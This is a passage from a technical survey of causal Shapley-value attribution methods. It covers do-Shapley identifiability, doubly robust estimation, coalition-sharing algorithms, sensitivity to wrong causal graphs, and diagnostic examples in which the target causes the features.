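and the call gets −1. Yet withdrawing the discount from customers who get a call would raise their renewal rate by 2 points. The discount has a positive effect when it enters first and an equally large negative one when it enters after the call, and the average hides both.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, examine this problem across many methods. They distinguish several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant and ask whether a score of zero establishes any of them. For Shapley values based on $do$, they find that features without an effect are guaranteed a score of zero, but a zero can also result from cancellation. They discuss the version that explains a model's output, but the same reasoning applies to a real outcome.

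Cancellation is possible because setting one more feature can move the expected outcome either up or down. A Shapley value based on the best achievable prediction error avoids this problem, since an additional feature can never make the best prediction worse. Raskutti and colleagues know of no general condition that rules out cancellation for values based on $do$, but they don't claim that it is common in practice. Checking more than one case can reveal effects that cancel in a single case. For example, a customer with a discount and no call has an attribution of 2 for the discount, which shows that discounts matter. If the features are independent and no hidden cause links them to the outcome, a feature that gets zero in every possible case has no effect on the expected outcome.

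The formula in the lemma by Raskutti and colleagues covers only setting the feature by itself, but the lemma also assumes that setting it changes nothing whichever other features are already set. Without that assumption, the guarantee would be false. In the earlier example, where the output is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, setting either feature alone leaves the expected output at 1/2, yet neither feature has a do-Shapley value of zero.

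A do-Shapley value can also be zero in two other ways, neither of which involves cancellation. A new price plan might make some customers spend much more and others much less, with no change in the average. The plan's do-Shapley value for spending would then be zero, even though the plan has a causal effect on the distribution of spending. Jung and colleagues note that their method also works for other quantities computed from that distribution, so the company could explain the probability that a customer spends less than some amount.

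A feature can also get zero because setting it to its actual value for everyone would leave the average outcome unchanged. Suppose small, medium and large discounts are equally common and lead to renewal rates of 40, 50 and 60 percent, and nothing else affects renewal. Giving everyone a medium discount would leave the average rate at 50 percent, so causal irrelevance itself requires an attribution of zero for a customer who has one. A large discount would still raise that customer's chance of renewal by 10 percentage points.

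## Estimating do-Shapley values from data

To compute do-Shapley values, the streaming company needs $E[Y\mid do(x_S)]$ for every coalition $S$. Depending on its causal graph, some of these expectations may be impossible to recover from records of what customers did. Even if they can all be recovered, the company still has to estimate $2^n$ expectations, more than a billion for 30 features, from a limited number of customers.

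### When records are enough

Witter and colleagues give a small example in which no amount of data is enough to estimate the effect of an intervention. A hidden variable $U$ with mean 0 affects both a feature $X$ and the outcome $Y$. In one world, $X=U$ and $Y=X-U$ plus noise. In another, $X=U$ and $Y$ is only noise. In the first world, $U$ exactly cancels the effect of $X$, so both worlds produce the same distribution of records, with $X$ and $Y$ unrelated. Yet setting $X$ to 1 raises the expected outcome to 1 in the first world and leaves it at 0 in the second. The effect of an intervention is identifiable if all models with the same graph and the same distribution of records give the same value for it.

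The existing ID algorithm determines whether the effect of a single intervention is identifiable, but checking every coalition this way would take $2^n$ runs. Jung and colleagues replace these runs with a single condition on the graph. All do-Shapley values are identifiable if no path of two-headed arrows, which stand for hidden common causes, connects a feature to one of its own children. A feature's children are the variables it directly affects, which may include $Y$.

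Checking the condition means starting at each feature, following the two-headed arrows as far as they lead, and looking for a child of that feature among the variables reached. For $n$ features, this takes $n$ searches over at most about $n^2$ arrows each, so the number of steps grows with $n^3$ and is on the order of 27,000 for 30 features.

The streaming company's graph without product need fails the condition, because a two-headed arrow connects discount to its child, renewal.

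A graph can fail the condition even though its do-Shapley values are identifiable. Take a chain $X_1\rightarrow X_2\rightarrow X_3\rightarrow Y$ in which $X_1$ shares one hidden cause with $X_3$ and another with $Y$. Two-headed arrows then lead from $X_3$ through $X_1$ to its child $Y$. But if someone sets $X_2$, the remaining association between $X_3$ and $Y$ is purely causal, because the path through $X_1$ has an unobserved collider. The effect of setting $X_2$ is identifiable by averaging over $X_1$, and this gives the effect of $X_3$ as well:

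$$E[Y\mid do(x_3)]=\frac{\sum_{x_1}E[Y\mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\,P(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\,P(x_1)}{\sum_{x_1}P(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)\,P(x_1)}.$$

Witter and colleagues prove that if the effect of setting each feature alone is identifiable, so is the effect of setting any coalition. This graph meets that condition, which takes only $n$ runs of the ID algorithm to check. The proof relies on an earlier result that an effect is unidentifiable only if hidden causes connect one of the set features, in a particular pattern, to variables further along its paths to $Y$. That pattern would also make the effect of setting that feature alone unidentifiable.

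They also state the converse, that no single attribution is identifiable unless all $n$ of these effects are. The chain $X_1\rightarrow X_2\rightarrow Y$, with a hidden cause shared by $X_2$ and $Y$, is a counterexample. The effect of setting $X_2$ is not identifiable, but $X_1$ makes no difference once $X_2$ is set, so $\phi_1=\tfrac12[v(1)-v(\varnothing)]$. Nothing confounds $X_1$, so the company could estimate $\phi_1$ from records.

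### The formula without hidden causes

If no hidden variable affects two of the variables in the graph, every coalition is identifiable. Jung and colleagues give the formula

$$E[Y\mid do(x_S)]=\sum_{x_{\bar S}}E[Y\mid x]\prod_{i\notin S}P(x_i\mid x_{pre(i)}),$$

where $pre(i)$ stands for all features that come before $i$ in the causal order. The features outside $S$ respond to the ones already set, much as in the chain-graph method for causal Shapley values. The difference is that the analyst can run a model $f$ but has to estimate $E[Y\mid x]$.

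One of their simulations shows how it works. $X_1$ and $X_3$ are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4. $X_2$ equals 1 whenever both of them do, and otherwise with probability 0.3. The outcome is $Y=3X_1+0.4X_2+X_3$ plus noise with mean zero. Setting $X_1$ changes the distribution of $X_2$, while setting $X_2$ leaves the other two as they were:

$$v(1)=\sum_{x_2,x_3}E[Y\mid x]\,P(x_3)\,P(x_2\mid x_1,x_3),\qquad v(2)=\sum_{x_1,x_3}E[Y\mid x]\,P(x_1)\,P(x_3).$$

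For a case in which all three features are 1, the values are:

| Coalition | ∅ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1,2 | 1,3 | 2,3 | 1,2,3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 3.01 | 3.63 | 3.20 | 3.74 | 3.80 | 4.40 | 3.80 | 4.40 |

The attributions are 0.617 for $X_1$, 0.101 for $X_2$ and 0.673 for $X_3$. $X_3$ has the largest attribution, even though the coefficient of $X_1$ is three times as large, because $X_1$ is usually 1 anyway.

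A second version of the simulation adds a hidden cause of $X_1$ and $X_3$. Neither $X_1$ nor $X_3$ is a child of the other, so the graph meets the condition. The formula for $v(1)$ stays the same. It uses $P(x_3)$ rather than $P(x_3\mid x_1)$ because setting $X_1$ removes the hidden cause's effect on $X_1$. In $v(2)$, the joint probability $P(x_1,x_3)$ replaces the product.

All these results assume that every combination of feature values can occur. The simulation violates this assumption because $X_2$ is never 0 when $X_1$ and $X_3$ are both 1. Computing $E[Y\mid do(X_2=0)]$ requires averaging over all values of $X_1$ and $X_3$, which are both 1 in 32 percent of cases. The data contain no outcomes with $X_2=0$ for those cases, so any estimate has to extrapolate.

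### Three ways to estimate one coalition

Jung and colleagues adapt three standard methods from causal inference, all of which can be illustrated with the streaming example. The service might have 1,000 customers. Of the 500 who need the product, 100 got a discount, and 80 of those renewed. Of the 500 who don't need it, 400 got a discount, and 160 of those renewed. As before, 48 percent of customers with a discount renewed, but 60 percent of all customers would renew if everyone got one.

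**Weighting** makes the customers with a discount represent everyone. One in five customers who need the product got a discount, so each of those 100 counts five times. Each of the 400 others counts 1.25 times. The estimate is $(80\cdot5+160\cdot1.25)/1000=0.6$. With several features, the weights multiply:

$$E[Y\mid do(x_S)]=E\Bigl[\,Y\prod_{i\in S}\frac{\mathbf 1[X_i=x_i]}{P(x_i\mid X_{pre(i)})}\Bigr].$$

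The indicator $\mathbf 1[X_i=x_i]$ is 1 for cases with the required value and 0 for the rest. Weighting fails if some group never has that value. In the three-feature simulation, the correct value of $E[Y\mid do(X_2=0)]$ is 2.8, but the weighted average approaches 1.52, because the cases with $X_1=X_3=1$ never have $X_2=0$ and so contribute nothing to it.

**Regression** can be used to predict each customer's chance of renewing with a discount. With a discount, 80 percent of customers who need the product renew, compared with 40 percent of the others. Each group contains half of the customers, so the average is again 0.6. If the coalition has several features, the analyst works backwards through the causal order. They regress the outcome on the last coalition feature and everything before it, then predict the outcome with that feature at its set value. They repeat both steps for each earlier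 coalition feature, using the latest predictions as the outcome.

**The doubly robust estimator** starts from the regression and uses the weights to correct it. Write $\mu(z)$ for the true renewal rate with a discount among customers with $Z=z$, where $Z$ is product need, and $h(z)$ for the true probability of getting a discount. Hats mark the fitted versions. The estimate is the average of

$$\hat\mu(Z)+\frac{\mathbf 1[\text{discount}]}{\hat h(Z)}\,\bigl(Y-\hat\mu(Z)\bigr).$$

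Suppose the regression omits need and predicts 0.48 for everyone. The average renewal rate is then 0.32 above the prediction among customers who need the product and 0.08 below it among the others. With the correct weights, the correction is $(100\cdot5\cdot0.32-400\cdot1.25\cdot0.08)/1000=0.12$, which raises the estimate to the correct value of 0.6. If the regression is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero within each group, so the correction also averages zero. If both the regression and the weights omit need, the estimate stays at 0.48.

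With large samples, and with $\hat\mu$ and $\hat h$ fixed, the error is

$$E\!\left[\frac{(\mu(Z)-\hat\mu(Z))\,(h(Z)-\hat h(Z))}{\hat h(Z)}\right].$$

The estimator's error contains the product of the two fitting errors, so it vanishes if either fitting error does. If both fitting errors shrink in proportion to $N^{-1/4}$ for $N$ customers, their product shrinks faster, in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 customers, for example, two fitting errors of around 0.1 lead to an error of around 0.01. For a coalition with several features on a graph without hidden causes, Jung and colleagues prove that the error is a sum of such products, one for each feature that is set. They fit the regressions and weights on one half of the data, average over the other half, then swap the halves and combine the results. This way, a flexible method is not evaluated on the cases it was fitted to.

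The estimators cover only two kinds of graph. The first has no hidden causes. In the second, no feature affects another, and features may share hidden causes with one another but not with $Y$. Jung and colleagues know of no general estimator for the other graphs that meet their condition.

They turn coalition estimates into attributions by averaging over $M$ random feature orders instead of all $n!$. This adds an error proportional to $M^{-1/2}$, whichever estimator they use.

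### How the estimators performed

The main simulations use the three features above on three graphs. One has no hidden causes, one has the hidden cause of $X_1$ and $X_3$, and one has that hidden cause but no effects among the features. Jung and colleagues drew between 100 and 1,000 samples, repeated each experiment 50 times, and fitted the regressions and weights with gradient boosting, the same kind of method used for the bike-rental model. They used 20 random orders of the features, but three features have only six orders and eight coalitions, so an exact calculation would have taken less computation and been less noisy.

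With ordinary fitting, the three estimators performed about equally well. When Jung and colleagues added errors that shrink like $N^{-1/4}$ to the fitted regressions and weights, the doubly robust estimator converged to the true values fastest and varied least. It also converged when they deliberately used a wrong model for either the regressions or the weights. These results agree with the theory.

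They also compared the ranking of the features with the ranking by true do-Shapley values. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

| Graph | Doubly robust do-Shapley | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause of $X_1$ and $X_3$ | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| No hidden causes | 0.8 | −0.74 |
| No effects among features | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The figure of −0.74 in the conditional column is hard to reconcile with the printed equations. On the graph without hidden causes, seven combinations of feature values can occur. In each, the exact conditional values either order the features as the do-Shapley values do or swap one neighbouring pair, so the correlation is 1 or 0.5. The average is about 0.8, or 0.7 if the features are ranked by absolute value. The reported figure must be at least partly due to estimation error or to a ranking method that the paper doesn't describe. Earlier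 examples showed that conditional values can credit features that have no effect, but this comparison adds little to the case against them.

A larger simulation of the streaming company uses nine features, up to 10,000 samples and 100 random orders. The doubly robust estimator again had the smallest errors. Jung and colleagues then averaged the absolute value of each feature's attribution over 100 customers and concluded that product need, which has the largest coefficient in their equation for renewal, also has the largest effect. But in their table, product need gets 0.12 and bug reports get 0.13, even though the coefficient for bug reports is only 0.015.

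### One causal model for every coalition

On a graph with hidden causes, each coalition can have its own formula, with its own regressions and probabilities to fit. Parafita and colleagues avoid the formulas. They fit a single structural causal model to the data and simulate every intervention in it:

1. Take the causal graph and give each variable an adjustable function of its parents and noise. Add a hidden variable for each two-headed arrow.
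2. Train the functions until the model reproduces the distribution of the records.
3. For a coalition $S$, replace the functions of its features with the constants $x_S$.
4. Draw the noise, compute the remaining variables in causal order, and average $Y$ over many draws.

The fitted functions don't have to resemble the real ones. If an effect is identifiable, any model with the right graph and the right distribution of records gives the right answer. If it isn't, the simulation still returns a number, but that number depends on which of the models that fit equally well came out of training. In the example of the two worlds, it could be 0 or 1. Checking identifiability is therefore more important here than with an explicit formula, because no such formula exists for an unidentifiable effect.

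Parafita and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data with five features and nonlinear relations. They repeated the experiment 30 times, explaining 1,000 cases each time, and compared a linear causal model with several based on neural networks. The better a model reproduced the distribution of the data, the closer its do-Shapley values came to the true ones. The linear model did worst. Results were similar when they hid a common cause of two features.

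In this test they explained the output of a trained predictor, so it doesn't show how well the method recovers attributions for a real outcome. They also left out the estimators of Jung and colleagues because, they said, those need manual work for each coalition. But on a graph without hidden causes, one formula covers all coalitions, and a comparison there would have been informative. The simulation approach has no doubly robust guarantee, and an error in one fitted function can carry over to every variable further down the graph.

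### Coalitions that share a value

A fitted model makes each coalition easy to evaluate, but there are still $2^n$ coalitions, many with the same value. In the salary example, setting age changes nothing once education and seniority are set, so the coalition of all three has the same value as the coalition of just those two. In general, a feature is redundant if the other features in the coalition block all its directed paths to $Y$.

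Parafita and colleagues use this in their Frontier-Reducibility Algorithm. It goes through a coalition from the last feature in the causal order to the first. It keeps any direct cause of $Y$. From every other feature, it searches forward along the arrows, stopping wherever it meets a later member of the coalition. If the search never reaches $Y$, the feature is redundant. The program then looks up the reduced coalition in a store of values it has already computed, and runs the simulation only if the value isn't there.

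On random graphs with up to 20 features, the share of coalitions that needed their own simulation approached the share of possible arrows present in the graph. With 10 percent of possible arrows present, the algorithm avoided about 90 percent of the simulations. In timed runs with 25 percent present, it was about ten times as fast as simulating every coalition and twice as fast as only storing results for reuse.

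The speedup was much smaller with 100 features and 1,000 random orders, where the run took 21 minutes instead of 26. Two coalitions seldom reduce to the same one in that setting because 1,000 orders cover so few of the possible coalitions. The algorithm also saves no computation if every feature affects $Y$ directly. This happens when $Y$ is the output of a model that reads all the features in the graph, and explaining such a model is a common reason for computing Shapley values.

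Witter and colleagues go further and rewrite the Shapley formula as a sum over the distinct values. They group coalitions into classes, each of which contains a smallest coalition, a largest one and everything in between. In the chain from season to temperature to rentals, there are three classes. The empty coalition and season alone each form one, and the third contains temperature with or without season. The formula becomes

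$$\phi_{\text{season}}=\tfrac12v(\text{season})-\tfrac12v(\varnothing),\qquad \phi_{\text{temp}}=v(\text{temp})-\tfrac12v(\text{season})-\tfrac12v(\varnothing).$$

With the earlier values of 0, 4 and 6, this gives 2 and 4, as before. A chain of ten features has 1,024 coalitions but only 11 classes. At the other extreme, if each feature affects $Y$ directly, every coalition is its own class.

Their exact algorithm finds the classes without listing all coalitions:

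1. Start with the coalition of all features, which is the largest in its class.
2. Delete the arrows into its members and see which members still have a directed path to $Y$. These form the smallest coalition in the class.
3. Remove one of those members. What remains is the largest coalition of another class. Do this for each of them in turn.
4. Repeat from step 2 for every new class until none are left.
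5. Evaluate $v$ once per class and add up the values with their weights.

If there are $r$ classes and $e$ arrows, and one evaluation of $v$ takes time $T$, the total time is proportional to $r(n+e+T)$. Because $r is not known in advance, Witter and colleagues also provide a version that uses a fixed number of evaluations. It starts from a random coalition of each size and moves to neighbouring classes, preferring those that carry more weight in the Shapley formula and never evaluating the same class twice. If the evaluations cover every class, the answer is exact. Otherwise, the algorithm passes the values it has computed to an existing estimation method, either LeverageSHAP or RegressionMSR. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) explains that RegressionMSR fits a simpler function to the known coalition values, computes the Shapley values of that function, and then corrects for the remaining differences.

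They tested this on tabular datasets from TALENT, a machine learning collection, and counted the classes in 156 of them. There were often far fewer than $2^n$ classes. The next table gives the median relative squared error of the attributions for each method, first with ordinary random coalitions and then with one coalition per class.

| Evaluations as a share of $r$ | RegressionMSR, random | RegressionMSR, by class | LeverageSHAP, random | LeverageSHAP, by class |
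|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0079 | 0.00038 | 0.0082 | 0.0098 |
| 50% | 0.00088 | 0.000011 | 0.0019 | 0.0048 |
| 75% | 0.00014 | 0.0000006 | 0.00048 | 0.00099 |
| 100% | 0.000004 | practically 0 | 0.00024 | practically 0 |

Sampling by class made RegressionMSR about 20 times as accurate with the smallest budget and over 200 times as accurate with 75 percent. Witter and colleagues write that their versions consistently beat the originals, but sampling by class increased LeverageSHAP's typical error with any budget below 100 percent. Mean errors were also much higher than the medians, so some attributions were still far from the true values. With the smallest budget, RegressionMSR's mean error was 0.35 with random coalitions and 0.06 with sampling by class. Searching the graph also takes extra time, so it is worthwhile mainly when each evaluation is slow.

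### When the graph is wrong

All of these methods take the graph as given. Suppose the streaming company draws the arrow between product need and bug reports backwards, as if reporting bugs made customers need the product. For the customer who needs the product, got a discount and reported bugs, the do-Shapley values change as follows.

| Graph | Need | Discount | Bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.185 | 0.065 | 0 |
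| One arrow reversed | 0.128 | 0.068 | 0.054 |

The bug report now gets exactly as much credit as conditional values gave it. Both graphs fit the records equally well, so more data would only make the company more certain of the wrong number. The doubly robust estimator would also converge to that number, because it protects against a badly fitted regression or badly fitted weights, but not against an arrow drawn in the wrong direction.

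Leaving out a hidden cause can be worse. If the company has no record of need and assumes that nothing confounds discount and renewal, it will treat the 48 percent renewal rate among customers with a discount as the rate it would get by giving everyone a discount. With discount as the only feature, the discount's attribution would be −0.07 instead of the correct +0.05.

Arrows missing from the graph affect the methods differently. The formula of Jung and colleagues for graphs without hidden causes conditions on all earlier features, so it gives the right answer even if the analyst has left out an arrow, as long as the causal order is right. A fitted causal model uses only the parents in the graph, so a missing arrow can distort its simulations. The shortcuts for coalitions that share a value depend entirely on which arrows are absent. If the salary graph lacked the arrow from age to seniority,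 both algorithms would treat age as redundant once education was set and ignore part of its effect. Unlike a reversed arrow, this mistake would show up in the data, because age and seniority would remain correlated among employees with the same education.

None of the experiments in these three papers measures how much a wrong graph affects the estimates. Jung and colleagues and Parafita and colleagues gave their estimators the correct graph. Parafita and colleagues list sensitivity to a wrong graph as a limitation, and Witter and colleagues leave it to future work. Witter and colleagues had no correct graphs for their datasets, so they used a search algorithm to learn a graph from each dataset and treated it as correct. This is good enough for measuring how fast and how precisely an algorithm computes Shapley values for a given graph, but the error figures above don't include any error caused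 by a wrong graph.

One of the learned graphs, for homes in Brazil with floor area as the outcome, shows how large that error can be. All eight features have a directed path to floor area, including the rent, the property tax and the cost of fire insurance, even though raising a home's rent does not change its floor area.

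## When the target causes the features

Doctors can infer a disease from a test result that the disease has changed, even though changing the result wouldn't change the disease. Martin and Haufe argue that do-Shapley values and causal Shapley values both fail in such anti-causal settings. Do-Shapley values, which explain the real outcome, assign no credit to the test result. Causal Shapley values, which explain the model's output, credit the test result but also credit a feature that carries no information about the disease on its own.

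### A diagnostic test with an attribution of zero

Their example is the earlier blood test:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U.$$

As before, 15 percent of patients have diabetes ($Y=1$). The noise $U$ has a standard deviation of 10, and the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $C$, has a standard deviation of 25. One patient ate a large breakfast ($c=100$) and has a reading of $g=135$.

The average reading is 115, so 135 looks worrying, but not after that breakfast. One would expect 125 from a healthy patient who ate it and 165 from a diabetic one. The reading is 10 away from the healthy value and 30 away from the diabetic one, which changes the log-odds of diabetes by $(10^2-30^2)/(2\cdot10^2)=-4$. They start at $\log(0.15/0.85)\approx-1.73$ and end at −5.73, a probability of 0.003. For any patient, the same calculation gives the best possible model,

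$$f(c,g)=\sigma\bigl(0.4\,(g-0.4c-109.34)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Do-Shapley values use $E[Y\mid do(\cdot)]$ instead of this model. Feeding someone a large breakfast doesn't change whether they have diabetes, and neither does fixing their glucose level by infusion. All four coalitions therefore have the value 0.15, and both features get zero. Efficiency still holds, because the attributions have to add up to $0.15-0.15=0$. The calculation doesn't include the drop from 0.15 to 0.003, which a doctor would want explained.

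The same thing happens for every patient, and in every task where no feature affects the target. Martin and Haufe point out that Parafita and colleagues first discard any variable that isn't a direct or indirect cause of $Y$. In this example, that would leave no features.

### The model's output is an effect of both features

Causal Shapley values replace $Y$ with $f(C,G)$. Neither feature affects diabetes, but the model reads both, so both affect its output.

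Setting the breakfast alone leaves the average prediction at 0.15. Nothing in the graph affects $C$, so setting it is equivalent to observing it, and the share of diabetics is the same at every size of breakfast. The first half of the two-feature formula is therefore zero, which leaves

$$\phi_C=\tfrac12\bigl[f(c,g)-E_C f(C,g)\bigr].$$

The last term is the average prediction if everyone had a glucose level of $g$ and kept their own breakfast. For $g=135$ it is 0.56, so $\phi_C=\tfrac12(0.003-0.56)=-0.28$. Because $f$ falls as the breakfast gets larger, the attribution at this glucose level is negative for any breakfast above about 63 and positive below that.

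| Kind of Shapley value | v(∅) | v(C) | v(G) | v(C,G) | φ for breakfast | φ for glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.003 | −0.18 | 0.04 |
| Marginal | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.003 | −0.32 | 0.17 |
| Causal | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.003 | −0.28 | 0.13 |
| Do-Shapley | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional row is the same for $Y$ and for $f$, because the best model is itself a conditional expectation of $Y$.

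The methods differ most on $v(G)$. Among patients with a reading of 135, 37 percent have diabetes. If someone set everyone's glucose to 135, the model's average predicted probability of diabetes would be 56 percent, while the actual share of patients with diabetes would stay at 15 percent. The model's average is higher than 37 percent because a high reading usually goes with a larger breakfast, and the infusion removes that association. Many patients would then have a high reading after an ordinary breakfast, a combination that normally indicates diabetes.

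Martin and Haufe found the same pattern by simulation. They trained an XGBoost model on three million simulated patients and estimated each expectation from 1,000 cases drawn under the intervention. Large breakfasts got negative causal Shapley values, much as they did with conditional values.

Martin and Haufe's printed formulas for both methods contain a misprint. They subtract $E[\,\cdot\mid do(X_j)]$, where $X_j$ is the feature being scored, whereas the formulas in Jung et al. and Heskes et al. subtract $E[\,\cdot\mid do(S)]$. Do-Shapley values are zero in this example either way. For causal values, the misprinted formula would give this patient −0.07 for breakfast and −0.28 for glucose, which add up to −0.35 instead of −0.147. It would also make the breakfast attributions average zero for every breakfast size. The negative pattern that Martin and Haufe report fits the correct formula,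 so the mistake is probably only in the text.

### Changing the breakfast never changes the prediction

Martin and Haufe object that breakfast gets credit although it is unrelated to diabetes. One can also object that what patients eat makes no difference to any patient's prediction, as long as the laboratory measures their glucose afterwards. The model uses the two features only through $G-0.4C$, which equals $85+40Y+U$ and doesn't depend on the breakfast. If this patient had eaten 60 instead of 100, the glucose reading would have been 119 instead of 135, and the prediction would still have been 0.003.

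The −0.28 comes entirely from the order in which glucose enters first, because breakfast's direct and indirect effects cancel exactly in the other order. When glucose enters first, its level is already fixed at 135, so a larger breakfast can no longer raise it, but the model still subtracts its correction for a large breakfast. The value splits into a direct part of −0.32, which comes from this correction, and an indirect part of +0.04, which comes from breakfast raising the glucose reading.

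Heskes and colleagues present their values as a feature's total effect on the prediction, and here that effect is zero. The example also violates Lee and colleagues' requirement that a feature get no credit if changing it could not have changed the result. The direct part on its own is accurate and useful to a developer, but in this case it equals the marginal Shapley value, which can be computed without a causal graph.

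### Why a good model needs the breakfast

Statisticians call a feature like $C$ a suppressor, because a model can use it to suppress noise in another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example with two features, $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is a disturbance. Subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. Anyone who reads the weights as importance will conclude that the two features contribute equally, although $x_2$ contains only the disturbance.

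Setting features doesn't remove this problem when the goal is to explain the model's output. Let the signal $s$ and the disturbance $d$ average zero, and take a case where $s=1$ and $d=4$, so that $x_1=5$, $x_2=4$ and the output is 1. If $x_2$ affects $x_1$, the causal Shapley values are 3 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. If a hidden cause produces the disturbance in both features, the values are 5 and −4. The disturbance is unrelated to the signal, yet a larger disturbance would increase the size of both attributions while the output stayed at 1. Do-Shapley values for $s$ would be zero for both features.

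A developer who removed the suppressor because of its odd attribution would make the model worse. In the blood test, the best model using both features misclassifies about 1.5 percent of patients, compared with about 5 percent for the best model using glucose alone. A patient might misread the negative bar for breakfast as advice to eat more carbohydrates, and a developer might misread it as a sign that the model has learned something absurd, when the model is making a sensible correction.

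### A cause and an effect of the same disease

Most medical records mix causes of a disease with its effects. Suppose that half of a population has a risk factor $A$, which raises the probability of a disease $Y$ from 0.1 to 0.3. The disease causes a symptom $B$, which 90 percent of sick people and 10 percent of healthy people have. The graph is $A\rightarrow Y\rightarrow B$. For a person with both the risk factor and the symptom, the values are:

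| Kind of Shapley value | v(∅) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A,B) | φ for risk factor | φ for symptom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Causal | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Do-Shapley | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

Do-Shapley values credit the risk factor and never the symptom, however strongly the symptom indicates the disease. They sum to 10 percentage points, although the probability of disease for someone with these features is 59 points above average. Crediting only the risk factor is right for a health service deciding what to prevent, since treating the symptom would not cure anyone, but it is no use to a doctor who wants to know why this patient probably has the disease.

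Do-Shapley values can also work better than conditional ones when some features cause the target and others are effects of it. Martin and Haufe simulated patients in whom a higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both affect two blood measurements. Conditional values made a high index look protective because the blood measurements are colliders. The simulation's equations give an index of 35 a do-Shapley value of +0.14 and both blood measurements a value of zero. The sign for body mass index is correct, but the values don't show whether the blood measurements are informative about diabetes.

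An analyst may not see these zeros, because Jung and colleagues require $Y$ to come last in the causal order, and someone who takes this as an instruction for preparing the data will put diabetes after glucose. When only glucose is set, their formula for graphs without hidden causes then averages $E[Y\mid c,g]$ over the usual breakfasts. When only breakfast is set, it averages over the usual glucose readings for that breakfast. The same averages produce the causal Shapley values. The analyst would get −0.28 for breakfast and 0.13 for glucose and would believe that these describe effects on diabetes, although both values are zero when the arrow runs correctly from diabetes to glucose.

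The target can also cause trouble for causal Shapley values, although their definition doesn't mention it and the user orders only the features. If the target is a disease that causes two symptoms, the user has to label the symptoms as having a hidden common cause. If the disease lies between a risk factor and a symptom, the graph needs an arrow from the risk factor to the symptom. Martin and Haufe make this point about the body mass index example, where one can't simply delete diabetes from the graph because part of the index's effect passes through it.

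Heskes and colleagues don't specify where the disease belongs in the causal order of their dementia example, so they leave open whether it causes the features. They assume that the two markers in the last block share a hidden common cause, which would be correct if the disease changes both. But if the disease also changes amyloid beta, which is in an earlier block, no choice of blocks and labels can represent that effect.

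### Should an effect get credit for its cause?

The zeros follow from what Jung and colleagues set out to measure, since their axiom of causal irrelevance requires them. Martin and Haufe themselves write that do-Shapley values are not designed for anti-causal settings. The criticism is therefore a warning about where to use the method rather than evidence of a flaw in its definition. The warning is important because diagnosis is such a common task.

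*Causal SHAP* (2025) also aims to give zero to every feature without a path to the target. Despite its name, it is a different method from that of Heskes and colleagues. It multiplies each feature's contribution by that feature's share of the total causal effects on the target. In the blood test all of these effects are zero, so the share is zero divided by zero, and the method needs another rule to produce attributions. The paper also requires the attributions to reflect the model's prediction, which all-zero attributions can't do when the prediction is 0.003 and the average is 0.15.

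Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) make the opposite complaint in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, that causal Shapley values give too much credit to effects. They want to explain what brought an outcome about, so they hold that an effect should never get credit for its cause. They check this on a chain $X\rightarrow M\rightarrow Y$, explaining each variable by the other two. Conditional Shapley values give credit to an effect in all three cases where a feature is an effect of the target. Causal Shapley values correctly give $Y$ no credit when $X$ is the target, but they give credit to $M$ when $X$ is the target and to $Y$ when $M$ is the target.

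We would expect this pattern when explaining the best predictor of each variable. The best predictor of $X$ uses only $M$, because $Y$ adds nothing once $M$ is known. The best predictor of $M$ uses both neighbours, $X$ and $Y$. The causal values credit an effect of the target whenever the predictor uses it, as they should if they are meant to explain the prediction.

An attribution method can't satisfy both complaints. Urbaniak and colleagues' standard gives the glucose reading zero for diabetes because the reading did nothing to cause the disease. Martin and Haufe's standard counts that zero as a failure, since the reading is the most informative test available. I expect most doctors to side with Martin and Haufe because they have to recognise the disease, and most epidemiologists to side with Urbaniak and colleagues because they have to prevent it.

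Raskutti and colleagues treat disagreements of this kind as different scientific questions, not as rival estimates of one quantity. Applied to the blood test, the notions of relevance that they distinguish give these answers:

| Question | Breakfast | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's output depend on this input? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the feature associated with diabetes on its own? | No | Yes |
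| Is it associated with diabetes once the other feature is known? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the best possible prediction get worse without it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does setting it change who has diabetes? | No | No |

Do-Shapley values give the correct answer to the question in the last row. Martin and Haufe want an explanation that agrees with the row on association, where breakfast and glucose differ. Raskutti and colleagues advise benchmarking methods against one another only if they target the same notion. By that rule, the blood test shows that do-Shapley values are the wrong choice for explaining a diagnosis, but it isn't evidence that they measure causal contributions badly.

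### What users take an attribution to mean

Causal Shapley values are harder to defend by pointing to their purpose. Heskes and colleagues can reply that these values explain the model, which does use the breakfast feature. An explanation that hid this would be wrong about the model. If a clerk typed 100 instead of 10 into the breakfast field, the prediction could change completely, and anyone investigating the mistake would need to know that the field affects it.

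Critics answer that people rarely look at attributions only to learn about a program. They want to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, or to learn something about the disease. Either way, they will take a negative value for breakfast as a statement about breakfast and diabetes. The original paper's wording encourages this reading. Its introduction refers to the total effect of features on the prediction, but its discussion refers to "the total effect of that feature on the target", and breakfast has no effect on the target in the blood test example.

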